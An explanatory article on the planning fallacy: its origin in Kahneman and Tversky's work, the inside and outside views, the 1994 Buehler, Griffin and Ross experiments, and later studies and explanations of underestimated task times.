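# The planning fallacy: origins, evidence, and the inside and outside views

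## What is the planning fallacy, and where did the idea come from?

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own task or project to finish sooner than it does, even when one knows that similar ones ran late. For example, a student may sincerely expect to finish an essay a week early despite having finished every essay of the past two years on the night before the deadline. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the error in the 1970s, during their long collaboration on how people judge uncertain things. They attributed it to people's forecasting method more than their temperament, arguing that people forecast from the plan in front of them and leave out what they know about how comparable plans turned out.

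### What counts as the fallacy

A late finish counts as the planning fallacy only if the person also knew something that should have corrected the forecast. The journal article *Backward planning*, on whether people predict better when they plan from the finish back to the start, distinguishes a basic underestimation bias from the planning fallacy, in which people guess low although they realise that similar tasks have taken longer. A person who has never renovated a kitchen, and knows nobody who has, might guess three weeks for a job that takes ten. That is a bad estimate but not the planning fallacy, because nothing the person knew contradicted it.

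Many writers leave out the condition about knowledge. For example, in *The Planning Fallacy*, the economists Brunnermeier and colleagues (2008) credit Kahneman and Tversky with the claim, without that condition, that people underestimate how long a task will take. They add that people spread their work badly and do most of it at the end, a claim that does not appear in the text where Kahneman and Tversky introduced the term.

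Lovallo and Kahneman (2003), in *Delusions of success*, an article for business executives, widened the term "planning fallacy" to cover underestimates of cost and risk as well as time, and overestimates of benefits. By that definition, a railway that opens on schedule but carries half the passengers its promoters forecast is also an example. McKinsey's *Better forecasting for large capital projects* applies the term to costs as well as completion times, but keeps the requirement that people know how similar tasks went.

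The definition determines what a study can show. Comparing predicted dates with actual ones is enough to show underestimation, but to show the fallacy in the narrow sense, a researcher must also ask people about their earlier tasks and find that they remember being late. Cost overruns, however many, bear only on the 2003 usage and are little evidence of what the forecasters believed.

### The argument of "Intuitive Prediction"

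Authors usually trace the idea to Kahneman and Tversky's paper "Intuitive prediction: Biases and corrective procedures", published in 1979 in the series *TIMS Studies in Management Science*. The term is at least two years older. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) used it in *Intuitive Prediction*, a technical report from June of that year, funded by the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Only a page or two of the report is about planning. Most of it explains how an analyst can help an expert make better estimates of uncertain quantities, such as a book's sales.

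The argument starts from a distinction between two kinds of information. Singular information is evidence about the particular case, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information, or base-rate data, describes how outcomes varied across similar cases, such as how other novels sold. A doctor predicting how long a patient will live can likewise use the patient's age and medical history, or population statistics. Kahneman and Tversky distinguished distributional information from a Bayesian prior probability, which depends on the order in which information arrives. A publisher who reads the manuscript before looking up sales figures still gets singular information from the manuscript and distributional information from the figures.

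For some questions, hardly any distributional information exists. In 1977, Kahneman and Tversky gave as examples the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. But based on their earlier experiments, they held that people give distributional information too little weight even when they have it, and rely on singular information even when it is scant and unreliable. They called this "perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction" and used planning as an example. They observed that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take, despite considerable experience of missing their own schedules.

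Such people take what was called in 1977 an "internal approach". They look at the components of the problem at hand and ask what particular difficulties it holds. A forecaster who takes an "external approach" treats the problem as one of many and asks how long such projects usually last, without trying to work out how this plan might go wrong.

Neglect of distributional information does not by itself explain why the internal approach produces forecasts that are too short. Elsewhere in the same report, Kahneman and Tversky describe how it makes people's high predictions too high and their low predictions too low. To explain why forecasts for plans are too short, they also argue that small risks add up. A building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out, the weather stays normal, and nothing else disrupts the work. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance of at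 least one may be large.

Some numbers of the right general size show how large. Suppose a project faces ten independent hazards, each with a 5% chance of occurring. The chance of escaping all ten is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60,$$

so the chance of meeting at least one is about 40%. With twenty such hazards it is 64%.

With fourteen hazards, the project has a 49% chance of running undisturbed. This is still by far the most likely single sequence of events, since any particular alternative, such as the strike happening and nothing else going wrong, has a probability of about 2.6%. A planner who pictures the future as one sequence will therefore reasonably choose the undisturbed one, and will be wrong more often than right. This calculation assumes that the hazards are independent. If hazards tend to occur together, as when a hard winter delays both the deliveries and the concrete, the chance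 of meeting at least one is lower, but a project that meets one will probably meet several.

Many planners add a margin to their estimates because they know that things go wrong. Kahneman and Tversky thought this "slippage factor" was rarely large enough, because people who adjust a number they have already produced tend to stay too close to it, an effect called anchoring. For example, a manager whose schedule comes to twelve months may add three. If comparable projects took thirty months, that margin covers only a sixth of the difference. The manager based the three months on the schedule, which contains no information about how far schedules usually slip.

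They also predicted when the error would be worst. Knowing a case in detail or being intensely involved in it should strengthen the error, as should anything else that makes the case look unique. If so, the people who know a project best are in the worst position to see it as one of many similar projects. The wording of the question should matter too. An expert who is asked what a new product will cost to develop breaks the total into components, but the same expert is likely to think of how far other developments overran when asked the equivalent question of what percentage the costs will exceed the budget by.

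Wishful thinking, or some other motive for naming an early date, could also explain the error. Kahneman and Tversky granted that motives sometimes play a part, but replied that the error often occurs even when forecasters face a penalty for underestimating time or cost. This would be a strong point, because a penalty should discourage anyone who names a low figure for advantage, but they gave no data or reference for it. The evidence in the report is slight: the remark about scientists and writers, and a 1970 study by J. B. Kidd of engineers who underestimated the time needed to repair power stations. Nobody had systematically evaluated the report's five-step corrective procedure either. The first experiments designed to test their 1977 theory of the error came seventeen years later, in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994).

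### The curriculum project

Kahneman most often explained the idea with a story about a meeting later dated to 1976, but the story does not appear in the 1977 report. Its fullest versions are in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) and *Beware the ‘inside view’*, an excerpt from Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. Its members were experienced teachers, a few of his psychology students and Seymour Fox, a curriculum specialist who was dean of education at the Hebrew University. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had written a detailed syllabus and a couple of chapters and had tried out some lessons. One afternoon Kahneman asked everyone to write down, before any discussion, how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the Ministry of Education.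 All the estimates, including Fox's, were between 18 and 30 months.

Kahneman then asked Fox how other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing had fared from a comparable stage. Fox, visibly uncomfortable, said that about 40% of them had given up. He could think of none among the rest that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. When Kahneman asked how the present team compared in skills and resources, Fox said it was slightly below average.

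Nobody disputed the figures or proposed stopping, and after a few minutes of talk the team went on as before. The book was ready about eight years later, by which time Kahneman had left the team and the country. The Ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used the textbook.

*Variants of Uncertainty* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981), a report that the journal *Cognition* published the following year, gives an earlier version of the story with different numbers. That version does not name Kahneman or Fox, and it does not give the outcome, as one would expect if the team was still working.

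| | 1981 telling | 1993 telling | 2011 telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's own estimates | 18 months to 3 years | 18 to 30 months | 18 to 30 months |
| Other teams that never finished | most | about 40% | about 40% |
| Time taken by teams that finished | 5 to 9 years, median 7 | 7 to 10 years | 7 to 10 years |
| Fate of the project | not told | finished about 8 years later | finished 8 years later, textbook never used |

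The 1993 and 2011 versions agree closely, but each contains an oddity. In 1993, Kahneman and Lovallo reported a failure rate of about 40%, then a few lines later called it "an even chance of failure", which is not a natural rounding of 40%. In 2011, Kahneman kept to 40% throughout but wrote that no one would have wanted to invest "six more years". That phrase fits a seven-year total counted from the start of the work better than it fits the question he says he asked Fox, which was about the time remaining.

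It is hard to say which set of figures is right. The 1981 version is closest in time to the event. Kahneman (2007), in *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, told an audience that he had retold the story so often that he did not know whether he remembered the story or the event. The main contrast is the same in every version. The team expected to need two or three years at most, but according to the expert, the typical team that finished had needed seven or more.

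The episode is an example of the planning fallacy, and not just a bad guess, because Fox knew other teams' record and still wrote down a date like everyone else's. Kahneman and Tversky add that several other participants could have estimated that record quite accurately. When a listener suggested in 2007 that Fox had perhaps been tactful, Kahneman disagreed, saying that Fox had never connected what he knew about other teams with his prediction for this one. This is Kahneman's interpretation of Fox's thinking, given thirty years later. The episode illustrates the planning fallacy only if that interpretation is right, since Fox may otherwise have known better and kept quiet out of politeness.

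By 1981 the internal approach had become known as the "inside view" and the external approach as the "outside view", the names they still have. The curriculum team's inside view consisted of a rough plan, the number of chapters to write and the pace of the chapters already written, with perhaps a few months added for safety. Kahneman later saw several faults in this extrapolation. The first chapters were easier than the rest, and the team's commitment was probably at its peak then. Above all, nobody could have listed in advance the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies that delayed the work. Fox did not have to list them, because the seven to ten years that other teams had taken already included their own troubles.

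The story is very weak evidence that the outside view forecasts well, and Kahneman himself called the accuracy of the forecast "surely a fluke". A single project might have taken twelve years, or collapsed in its third, even if Fox's figures were a good guide to projects of that kind. Kahneman instead argued on general grounds that, given a well-chosen set of comparison cases, the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies and can reveal that an inside forecast is far off. The team had a better forecast within minutes but refused to act on it, so a good forecast may not be enough to change a plan.

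### Bold forecasts, timid choices

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo argued that the planning error is part of a larger pattern in which decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique. They said this makes forecasts too optimistic, because people anchor on plans and scenarios and neglect the statistics of the past. It also makes people too cautious when choosing among risks, because they consider each risk apart from the others they will take in future.

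A simple bet illustrates this caution. A coin toss pays $200 for heads and costs $100 for tails. Many people refuse it, and someone to whom losing $100 feels as bad as winning $200 feels good has no reason to accept a single toss. Over 100 tosses, however, the expected gain is $5,000, and the player loses money only if heads comes up 33 times or fewer, which happens about once in 2,300 times. Most people will never be offered this exact bet 100 times, but they do face many modest, favourable, unrelated risks over the years. If they judge each one in isolation and decline it, they give up a profit that is nearly as certain. A company does the same when its managers each turn down every venture that might embarrass them.

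The two errors have the same cause but push a decision in opposite directions. An executive who is too averse to risk may still approve a project because they overrate its prospects, and for a given project the errors could cancel out. But they may not be the same size, and correcting only the forecast could leave a firm more timid than before.

Ten years later Lovallo and Kahneman addressed executives in the article that widened the planning fallacy to costs, risks and benefits. The wider definition covers more errors that could also have other explanations. Flyvbjerg (2013), in his comment *Delusions of Success*, praised the article's account of overoptimism and of the outside view, but objected that Lovallo and Kahneman underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. A promoter who cooks a forecast does not believe it, and so does not commit the planning fallacy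 in any of its psychological senses. Inside an organisation the incentive is often the opposite of the penalties that Kahneman and Tversky had in mind in 1977, because a low estimate wins approval and the bill comes later, perhaps to somebody else. An outsider cannot tell an honest underestimate from a cooked one from the budget and the final accounts alone.

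## What did the 1994 experiments by Buehler, Griffin and Ross show?

Buehler and colleagues looked for the planning fallacy in students' predictions of when they would finish theses, essays and household chores. The students had no budget to win, so they lacked a promoter's reasons to distort a forecast. The researchers had found little earlier psychological research on the fallacy. The closest was Kidd's work on power stations, but the engineers in it were predicting the work of whole teams, and their forecasts reflected group judgments, which are often more extreme than one person's.

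The researchers expected people to underestimate their own completion times but not other people's. They also expected people to think about their plan while predicting, and to neglect how earlier tasks had gone. Finally, they expected people who do remember being late to explain it in a way that makes it seem irrelevant to the next task. For example, an academic who never gets through the work she takes home on Fridays may blame a visit from her in-laws. They are away this weekend, so she expects to finish everything.

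In a classroom survey, students said they had finished about two thirds of their previous projects later than they expected. The narrow definition of the fallacy requires that people know their own record of missed predictions, and this survey is the paper's most direct evidence that students do. All the participants in the five studies that followed were psychology students, so it is unclear how far the results extend to other people.

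### How late the students were

In the first study, an interviewer telephoned 37 students in the final semester of an honours thesis course at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Each student gave three predictions of when they would submit their thesis, and the course coordinator recorded when they did.

| Prediction | Average (days from the call) | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
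| If everything went as well as it could | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| If everything went as poorly as it could | 48.6 | 48.7% |

On average the students took 55.5 days to finish, three weeks longer than their best estimates. Just over half of them missed even their worst-case dates, although on average students finished only about a week after those dates, a gap that could be due to chance. These averages cover only the 33 students who finished. The other four had not submitted two semesters after the survey, so the average delay for the whole group was longer.

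The predictions were still informative. Their correlation with the actual times was 0.77, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. A supervisor could have used the students' best estimates to guess who would finish first, but would have badly misjudged when they would finish.

A thesis is an unusual task, and the students' theses had no external deadline. The students might also have wanted to make a good impression, or have named dates they only hoped to meet. To address these objections, the researchers asked 104 other students to name one piece of schoolwork and one other job, such as fixing a bicycle, that they intended to finish within a week. The schoolwork took an average of 10.7 days, compared with a predicted 5.8, and the other jobs took 9.2 days, compared with a predicted 5.0. These averages leave out 22 jobs that the students had not finished by the end of the semester.

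Some of the students knew from the start that the researchers would check their accuracy, and their forecasts were just as optimistic as everyone else's. The students also felt 74% certain of meeting their predictions for schoolwork but met only 37% of them, and for other jobs they felt 70% certain but met only 43%. They would presumably have been less sure if they had only been expressing a hope. The study's weak point is that it relied on the students to report when they finished, but a student who fudged the date would probably have moved it towards the prediction, making the bias look smaller.

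Most of these students finished later than they had predicted but still met their deadlines. The 62 whose schoolwork had an external deadline had an average of 12.9 days to finish it. They predicted that they would need 5.9 days on average but took 11.0, and four out of five met the deadline. Their finishing times correlated strongly with the deadlines (0.82), but their predictions correlated only weakly with them (0.23).

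### What they thought about while predicting

To find out how people make such forecasts, the researchers left each of 78 students alone with a tape recorder to say every thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. The students predicted 6.0 days on average and reported taking 7.1.

Raters who did not know the hypotheses sorted the 247 audible remarks by topic. On average, 74% of a student's remarks were about the future and only 7% were about the past. Nearly all the remarks about the future were plans in which the work went smoothly, and most of those about the past recalled projects that the student had finished on time. One student mentioned that every other paper for the class had been late, but this only made the student want to hand in the current one on time.

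These recordings support the idea that people neglect the past, but people don't voice everything that influences their predictions. Only 15% of the remarks concerned the deadline, yet the predictions and deadlines had a correlation of 0.87. Memories of past tasks could also influence predictions without being mentioned. Roy (2014), in *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism*, argues that people do draw on the past but often remember tasks as shorter than they were.

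Students who talked about the past did not predict noticeably better. Such remarks made up 12% of the thoughts of those who finished on time and 5% of the thoughts of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers pointed out that there were too few such remarks to test properly whether using the past helps people predict.

After predicting, the same students described and explained one occasion when they had finished a project later than expected and one when a friend had. On seven-point scales, raters judged the causes students gave for their own lateness to be more temporary than those they gave for the friend's (4.7 against 3.8) and more specific to the one project (4.2 against 3.6). The students also blamed other people and circumstances somewhat more for their own lateness (3.4 against 2.9), though chance could explain that difference. For example,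 a student might say that a friend was late because he puts things off, but blame a broken printer for being late himself.

A later experiment had similar results. Students explained why they had or had not finished a computer tutorial by the time they had predicted. Those who finished late rated their reasons as more temporary and more specific than those who finished on time did, but not significantly more external.

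The researchers acknowledged other explanations for both results. Students who could choose which late project to describe may have chosen one that really was exceptional. With the tutorial, students with stable lives may tend to finish on time, and may be right to attribute this to a lasting cause. The students also gave their own explanations after making their predictions, so the results do not show that explaining lateness away makes the next forecast too early.

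### Reminding people of the past

If people neglect the past, reminding them of it might help. The researchers tested this with the computer tutorial, which took about an hour. They gave 123 students a deadline of either one week or two, and the computer recorded when each student finished, without the students' knowledge. The researchers divided the students at random into three groups:

- **Control:** these students predicted when they would finish, with no reminder of the past.
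- **Recall:** these students first reported how far ahead of the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and then predicted with instructions to keep those experiences in mind.
- **Recall-relevant:** these students reported the same history, then worked out when they would finish if they finished as far ahead of the deadline as usual. They also described a plausible way, based on their past experience, in which the tutorial could end up taking that long. Only then did they predict.

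| | Control | Recall | Recall-relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29.3% | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Average signed error (days) | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Average absolute error (days) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Recalling past completion times made no significant difference on its own. Students in the recall group had just reported that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but they still expected to finish this assignment about five days before. Only the recall-relevant group avoided the bias, because its members predicted later dates. Actual completion times did not differ significantly between the groups.

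Buehler and colleagues had expected this result. They thought people use a past experience as evidence only if they connect it to the task at hand, and that the two extra steps made the students do so. But the details fit this explanation only loosely. Even in the recall-relevant group, students who remembered finishing closer to their deadlines did not predict significantly later dates, and only one in eight mentioned the past when listing their thoughts. The exercise may instead have made them think something unforeseen would probably go wrong, or simply led them to add a few days.

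The researchers also could not tell which of the two steps mattered. Imagining any slower course of events without reference to the past might have been enough, but no group did only that.

### Less bias, same error

The recall-relevant forecasts were almost exactly right on average, but individually they were as far off as those of the control group. A forecast that is two days too early (−2) and one that is two days too late (+2) have an average signed error of zero, but an average absolute error of two days.

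The two averages together show how much of a group's error lay in each direction. Let $E$ be the average number of days by which forecasts were too early, counting a forecast that was not too early as zero, and let $L$ be the same for forecasts that were too late. Then

$$\text{signed error} = L - E, \qquad \text{absolute error} = L + E.$$

For the thesis students' best estimates, the signed error was −21.6 days and the absolute error was 22.6, so $E = 22.1$ and $L = 0.5$. Nearly all the error came from predicted dates that were too early. For the worst-case predictions, the signed error shrank to −6.9 days but the absolute error was 23.2, so $E$ was about 15 and $L$ about 8. Asking for the worst case reduced the error from early dates by seven days but increased the error from late dates by nearly eight. The same happened on a smaller scale with the tutorial, where $E$ was about 1.5 days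 and $L$ about a quarter of a day in the control group, but both were close to one day in the recall-relevant group.

This can happen when most people are slightly late and a few are extremely late, as the thesis students were. Suppose four students each finish 5 days later than predicted and a fifth finishes 80 days later, for an average delay of 20 days. Adding 20 days to all five forecasts would remove the bias, but four forecasts would then be 15 days too late and the fifth would still be 60 days too early. The average absolute error would rise from 20 days to 24. To eliminate the error, the students would need to know which of them faced the long delay, and being more pessimistic in general would not help them find out.

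The value of removing the bias without improving accuracy depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Students in the recall-relevant group were twice as likely as those in the control group to finish the tutorial by their predicted time, which helps anyone waiting for the work. But a professional forecaster who is as likely to be wildly pessimistic as wildly optimistic will lose clients. The researchers suspected that the students lost little by missing their own predictions for the tutorial as long as they met the deadline.

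### Where the students' history pointed

The students' predictions would have been less accurate if they had relied only on their reported history. They remembered finishing similar assignments an average of 1.3 days before the deadline. Half had a one-week deadline and half a two-week deadline, so finishing 1.3 days early would have meant taking about 9.2 days on average. The control group predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, which made their predictions 1.3 days too early. Predictions based on their history would have been about 2.4 days too late.

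The researchers did not know why the students finished the tutorial so much earlier than they said they finished other assignments. They concluded that they still lacked compelling evidence that people can predict more accurately by using memories of their own performance.

In a later plain-language article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Buehler wrote that students typically admit that they finish close to deadlines, insist that they will finish the next project well ahead, and then finish right at the deadline as usual. In the 1994 experiment, however, the control group finished the tutorial nearly four days before the deadline on average. Buehler was also summarising later research, which may fit the description better.

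Regularly finishing close to deadlines is also different from regularly missing one's own predictions. A student who always plans to finish on the last evening, and does so, is not showing the planning fallacy. Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, later asked people how far they had missed their predictions instead of how close to their deadlines they had finished.

### Predicting for someone else

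In the last study, another 123 students acted as observers. Each predicted when one of 41 students from the tutorial's control group (the actors) would finish, with three observers per actor. All three knew the actor's deadline and the actor's own prediction. One also saw the thoughts the actor had written down while predicting, another saw the actor's report of past completion times, and the third saw both.

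On average, the actors predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. As the researchers had expected, the observers did not underestimate the time, but they overestimated it by an average of 1.7 days. They were no more accurate than the actors, with an average absolute error of 2.7 days compared with 1.8, though that difference could be due to chance.

Almost half of the observers mentioned the actor's past when they listed their thoughts, compared with 2% of the actors. But attention to the past explains only part of the observers' caution, because those who saw the actor's thoughts but not the past completion times still predicted 8.0 days. More than half of that group mentioned problems that might arise, compared with about a tenth of the actors. The researchers suggested that actors are absorbed in working out how to do the task, while observers are judging whether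 someone else's completion date is believable.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross expected that observers could err in either direction. An observer who relies on a person's record will predict too late a date if that person finishes sooner than usual, as happened with the tutorial, and too early a date if the person finishes later.

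## How general is the bias, and what explains it?

The 1994 experiments tested psychology students' predictions about theses, school projects and everyday jobs. Other researchers have since collected predictions about tax returns, surgery, piano playing and paper folding, and their results vary a good deal. Much of the variation depends on whether people predict when they will finish a task or how long they will spend working on it.

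### Replications

No one seems to have run a preregistered direct replication of the 1994 experiments, which would repeat the same procedure, with the methods and analysis publicly fixed before data collection. There also seems to be no meta-analysis that pools the later results into one estimate of the bias. *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (Munnich, Ortega and colleagues, 2018) reports a failed attempt to replicate a 2004 method for reducing the bias.

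There are many conceptual replications. *Backward planning* cites studies in which people underestimated completion times for personal, academic and work-related tasks. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2008) reproduces figures from a 2005 review by the psychologists Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie. In one experiment, people building a computer stand underestimated the time it would take by 36%, and in another, students in a programming class underestimated an 11-hour project by 18%. Such comparisons replicate the underestimation, but not necessarily the fallacy in the narrow sense. Without a meta-analysis, it is also hard to tell how large the bias usually is, or how many studies found no bias and stayed unpublished.

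### Finishing dates and working hours

A student may need six hours to write an essay (the performance time) but take nine days to finish it (the completion time) because of other courses, a cold and a weekend away. The 1994 experiments measured completion times, which people usually underestimate. The evidence on performance times is mixed. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012), in *From Origami to Software Development*, reviewed predictions of performance time and found more reports of underestimation than overestimation in engineering and management research, but not in psychology. They added that many studies don't distinguish the two kinds of prediction.

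A later book, *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018), puts the average absolute error at 20–30%, with no general tendency to overestimate or underestimate. Even software developers, who are notorious for delays, did not underestimate small tasks. For projects of at least 100 work hours, however, the median overrun was about 20%. *Time Predictions* also warns against treating unbiased predictions in the laboratory as evidence that people predict well elsewhere. Laboratory tasks have to be short, and researchers usually remove the sources of delay that people face at home, such as missing screws and unhelpful friends.

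People often overestimate how long very short tasks take. In an experiment by Burt and Kemp that the 2005 review describes, students overestimated the time to buy a stamp by 174% and the time to sort a deck of cards by 245%. Each task took less than a minute. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks lasting 1 to 15 minutes and found that people tended to overestimate those under two minutes and underestimate longer ones.

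Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cautioned in 2012 that random error can produce some of this pattern. Suppose a job takes 40 minutes on a good day and 80 on a bad one, and good and bad days are equally common. A worker who always predicts 60 minutes is right on average. But a researcher who sorts the jobs by how long they took will find that the worker overestimated the short ones by 20 minutes and underestimated the long ones by 20. Random error cannot explain the result for stamps in this way, because that result comes from comparing all the students' predictions for one errand with all their times.

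The pattern also depends on whether people estimate time or work. Fradera (2011), in *Productivity forecasts depend on whether you focus on work completed*, describes experiments in which Halkjelsvik and colleagues asked people how much work they would complete in a fixed period. People expected to be less productive in a long period than in a short one. They underestimated how long large tasks would take, but they also underestimated how much work they would complete in long periods. General optimism would explain only the first error. Part of the error on large tasks may therefore come from estimates that grow more slowly than the quantity being estimated.

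### Overruns without biased forecasts

Projects can overrun even when forecasters are not biased. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out that people are more likely to start a project if they have underestimated how long it will take. Suppose ten households consider repainting their kitchens, which would take each of them 40 hours. Five guess 30 hours and five guess 50, so their guesses are right on average. If only the five who guessed 30 go ahead, all five will overrun by ten hours.

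Tasks can also overrun by more than they can finish early. A task predicted to take two hours can run six hours over, but it can finish at most two hours early. A few long delays outweigh many small savings, so someone who always predicts the typical outcome will be late on average. The long delays are also easier to remember.

Neither effect explains why the thesis students in the 1994 study finished late. They were already committed to writing a thesis, whatever date they predicted. If their best estimates had matched the typical outcome, about half of them would have met those estimates, but only 30% did. Both effects do matter for lists of projects that ran late, so such lists alone cannot show that the planners were biased.

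### In the operating room

For *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room*, Katt, Tawfik and colleagues (2021) studied 759 operations by nine surgeons, who were asked to estimate two times for each. Operating time ran from the first incision to the finished dressing, and total room time from the patient's arrival in the room to their departure. Total room time includes other people's work and the waits between steps, but it is not quite a completion time because it leaves out any delay before the patient arrives.

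| Average per case (minutes) | Estimated | Actual | Signed error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating time | 56.4 | 55.4 | +1.0 | 12.3 |
| Total room time | 78.2 | 82.7 | −4.5 | 14.3 |
| Room time outside the operation | 21.8 | 27.3 | −5.5 | not given |

The last row is the second row minus the first. It shows that the surgeons estimated the time for their own work about right on average, but underestimated by a fifth the time that staff spent on tasks such as anaesthesia, setting up and moving the patient.

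On average, the surgeons underestimated total room time by about 5%. Four of the nine significantly underestimated it, and none significantly overestimated it. The abstract gives the underestimate as 17.3%, but that figure is the average absolute error, which also counts overestimates.

The surgeons compared their estimates with the actual times after each case. Between the first and last quarter of cases, their absolute error for operating time fell from 13.6 minutes to 10.9, but their error for room time did not improve. Katt and colleagues suggest that the remaining delays were outside the surgeons' control. The feedback and the surgeons' experience may have kept the bias small. Eight of the nine had practised for more than ten years.

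The surgeons underestimated room time by 20.5 minutes in cases that lasted more than two hours and overestimated it by 1.3 minutes in cases under an hour. The bias appears to grow with the size of the task, but random error would produce some of the same pattern if the researchers sorted the cases by actual room time, as they seem to have done.

### Earlier tasks, groups and cultures

Familiarity with the exact task can make a large difference. In the first of three experiments in *Knowledge of Previous Tasks* (Thomas and König, 2018), 40 students did two tasks a week apart. Half formatted an essay on a computer both times. The other half built a toy castle in the first week and formatted the essay in the second. All of them learned how long their first task had taken as soon as they finished it.

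| Average minutes | Essay, then essay | Castle, then essay |
|---|---|---|
| First task: predicted | 15.6 | 20.5 |
| First task: actual | 33.8 | 18.8 |
| Second task: predicted | 33.4 | 19.7 |
| Second task: actual | 30.1 | 38.1 |

Students who had already done the essay overestimated how long it would take by an average of 8%, while those who had built the castle underestimated it by 46%. Each group's average prediction for the essay was within a minute of the time its first task had taken. This suggests that the students did use the past, even when it was a poor guide, contrary to the idea that people neglect it. Individual predictions could still be far off, even among the students who repeated the essay, whose errors had a standard deviation of 16 minutes on a half-hour task.

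Group discussion seems to make predictions more optimistic. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) describes three studies by Buehler and two colleagues. In two of them, hundreds of business students predicted how long the stages of a group project would take, first individually and then together after discussion. In the third, people predicted how long their group would need for a puzzle after the researchers told them how long other groups had taken. Group predictions were more optimistic than individual ones in all three studies, even in the third, where people knew other groups' times. Participants' notes suggested that discussion drew their attention to encouraging things, such as their team-mates' ability.

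Evidence on culture is thin and inconsistent. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of Japan, Canada and the United States that found no cultural effect. But in *Time Prediction*, a 2021 conference poster, Guan and Wang reported that people overestimated how long they would take, and that Asian participants overestimated by more. If their tasks were short, the overestimation would be unsurprising. *I Can Do It in No Time!* (2026) extends the comparison in two studies, one of European-American and Asian adults and one of European-American, Asian-American and Chinese college students.

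### Misremembering the past

In a 2005 review, Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed that people do consult the past, but remember tasks as shorter than they were. Roy later suggested that people form a general estimate of how long a kind of task takes, based on past experience, and adjust it for the case at hand. If the general estimate is too short, the prediction will usually be too short as well.

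This account and Kahneman and Tversky's differ most clearly on unfamiliar tasks. If people ignore the past and imagine a smooth plan, they should be at least as optimistic about a task they have never done as about a familiar one. If the bias comes from memory, estimates for a new task should be largely free of it.

An experiment with pianists favours the memory account. Boltz, Kupperman and Dunne asked them how long it would take to play a piece that lasted about three minutes. According to the 2005 review, the pianists overestimated the time by 48% for a piece they had practised for about 4 hours and by 11% for one practised for 15 hours, but underestimated it by 19% for one practised for 35 hours. Thomas and König's students showed the opposite pattern, underestimating the time for the essay by half at first and slightly overestimating it once they had done it.

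Correcting people's memories should also correct their predictions. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, told students how long they had really taken on a similar task, and their predictions improved. But in Thomas and König's third experiment, telling some of the students how long the first task had taken made no difference to the bias.

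Prompting people to think about the past is not enough to decide between the accounts. Brady, Wolters and Yu (2022), in *Self-regulation of time*, had 210 undergraduates choose a real academic task that they planned to do in one sitting. About half first answered questions about similar tasks and likely obstacles, but their estimates were no more accurate than the other students'. They may have failed to apply what they remembered, or their memories may have been wrong.

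The memory account explains much less about predictions of completion times. A student may remember six hours of writing as four, but they spent most of the nine days on other things. In the 1994 tutorial experiment, the dates implied by the students' own memories were later than the dates they predicted, so a bias towards remembering tasks as short cannot explain those predictions.

Griffin and Buehler, two of the 1994 researchers, published a comment on the memory account in the same issue of *Psychological Bulletin* as the review. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie replied by defending the "broad applicability of memory bias and its coexistence with the planning fallacy". That title suggests they thought both explanations could be true. People could underestimate how long the work takes because of memory bias, and also underestimate the time needed for everything around it because they neglect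 past delays.

### Wanting to finish early

People may also believe they will finish early because they want to. Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald tested this in 1997 with tax returns. People who expected a refund typically predicted that they would file 27.6 days before the deadline, but filed 15.2 days before it. Those who expected no refund predicted 16.9 days and filed 12.9 days before it. The people expecting refunds therefore predicted that they would file almost 11 days earlier than the others did, but filed only about 2 days earlier.

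The refunds were not randomly assigned, and Brady and colleagues point out that people with larger refunds may have more complicated returns. The second 1997 study avoided this problem by offering some participants money for finishing a word puzzle quickly. Those offered money underestimated their time by 9%, while the others overestimated theirs by 5%. The incentive affected predictions even though all participants knew how long they had taken in timed practice rounds.

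Brunnermeier and colleagues built an economic model in which some self-deception pays. Suppose a job needs 12 hours of work over two days, and the unpleasantness of a day's work is half the square of the hours. A realistic worker does 6 hours each day. An optimistic worker thinks less work remains, and so does only $w$ hours on the first day and expects to do the same on the second, but then has to do the remaining $12-w$. The worker suffers on the first day, suffers in anticipation of the second, and then suffers the second day itself, for a total of

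$$\frac{w^2}{2}+\frac{w^2}{2}+\frac{(12-w)^2}{2}.$$

This total is 54 for the realist, who works 6 hours on the first day, and is lowest, at 48, when $w=4$. The best-off worker therefore believes the whole job needs 8 hours, does 4 on the first day, and then has 8 left for the second. This worker gains more from expecting an easy second day than they lose by having to work a longer one.

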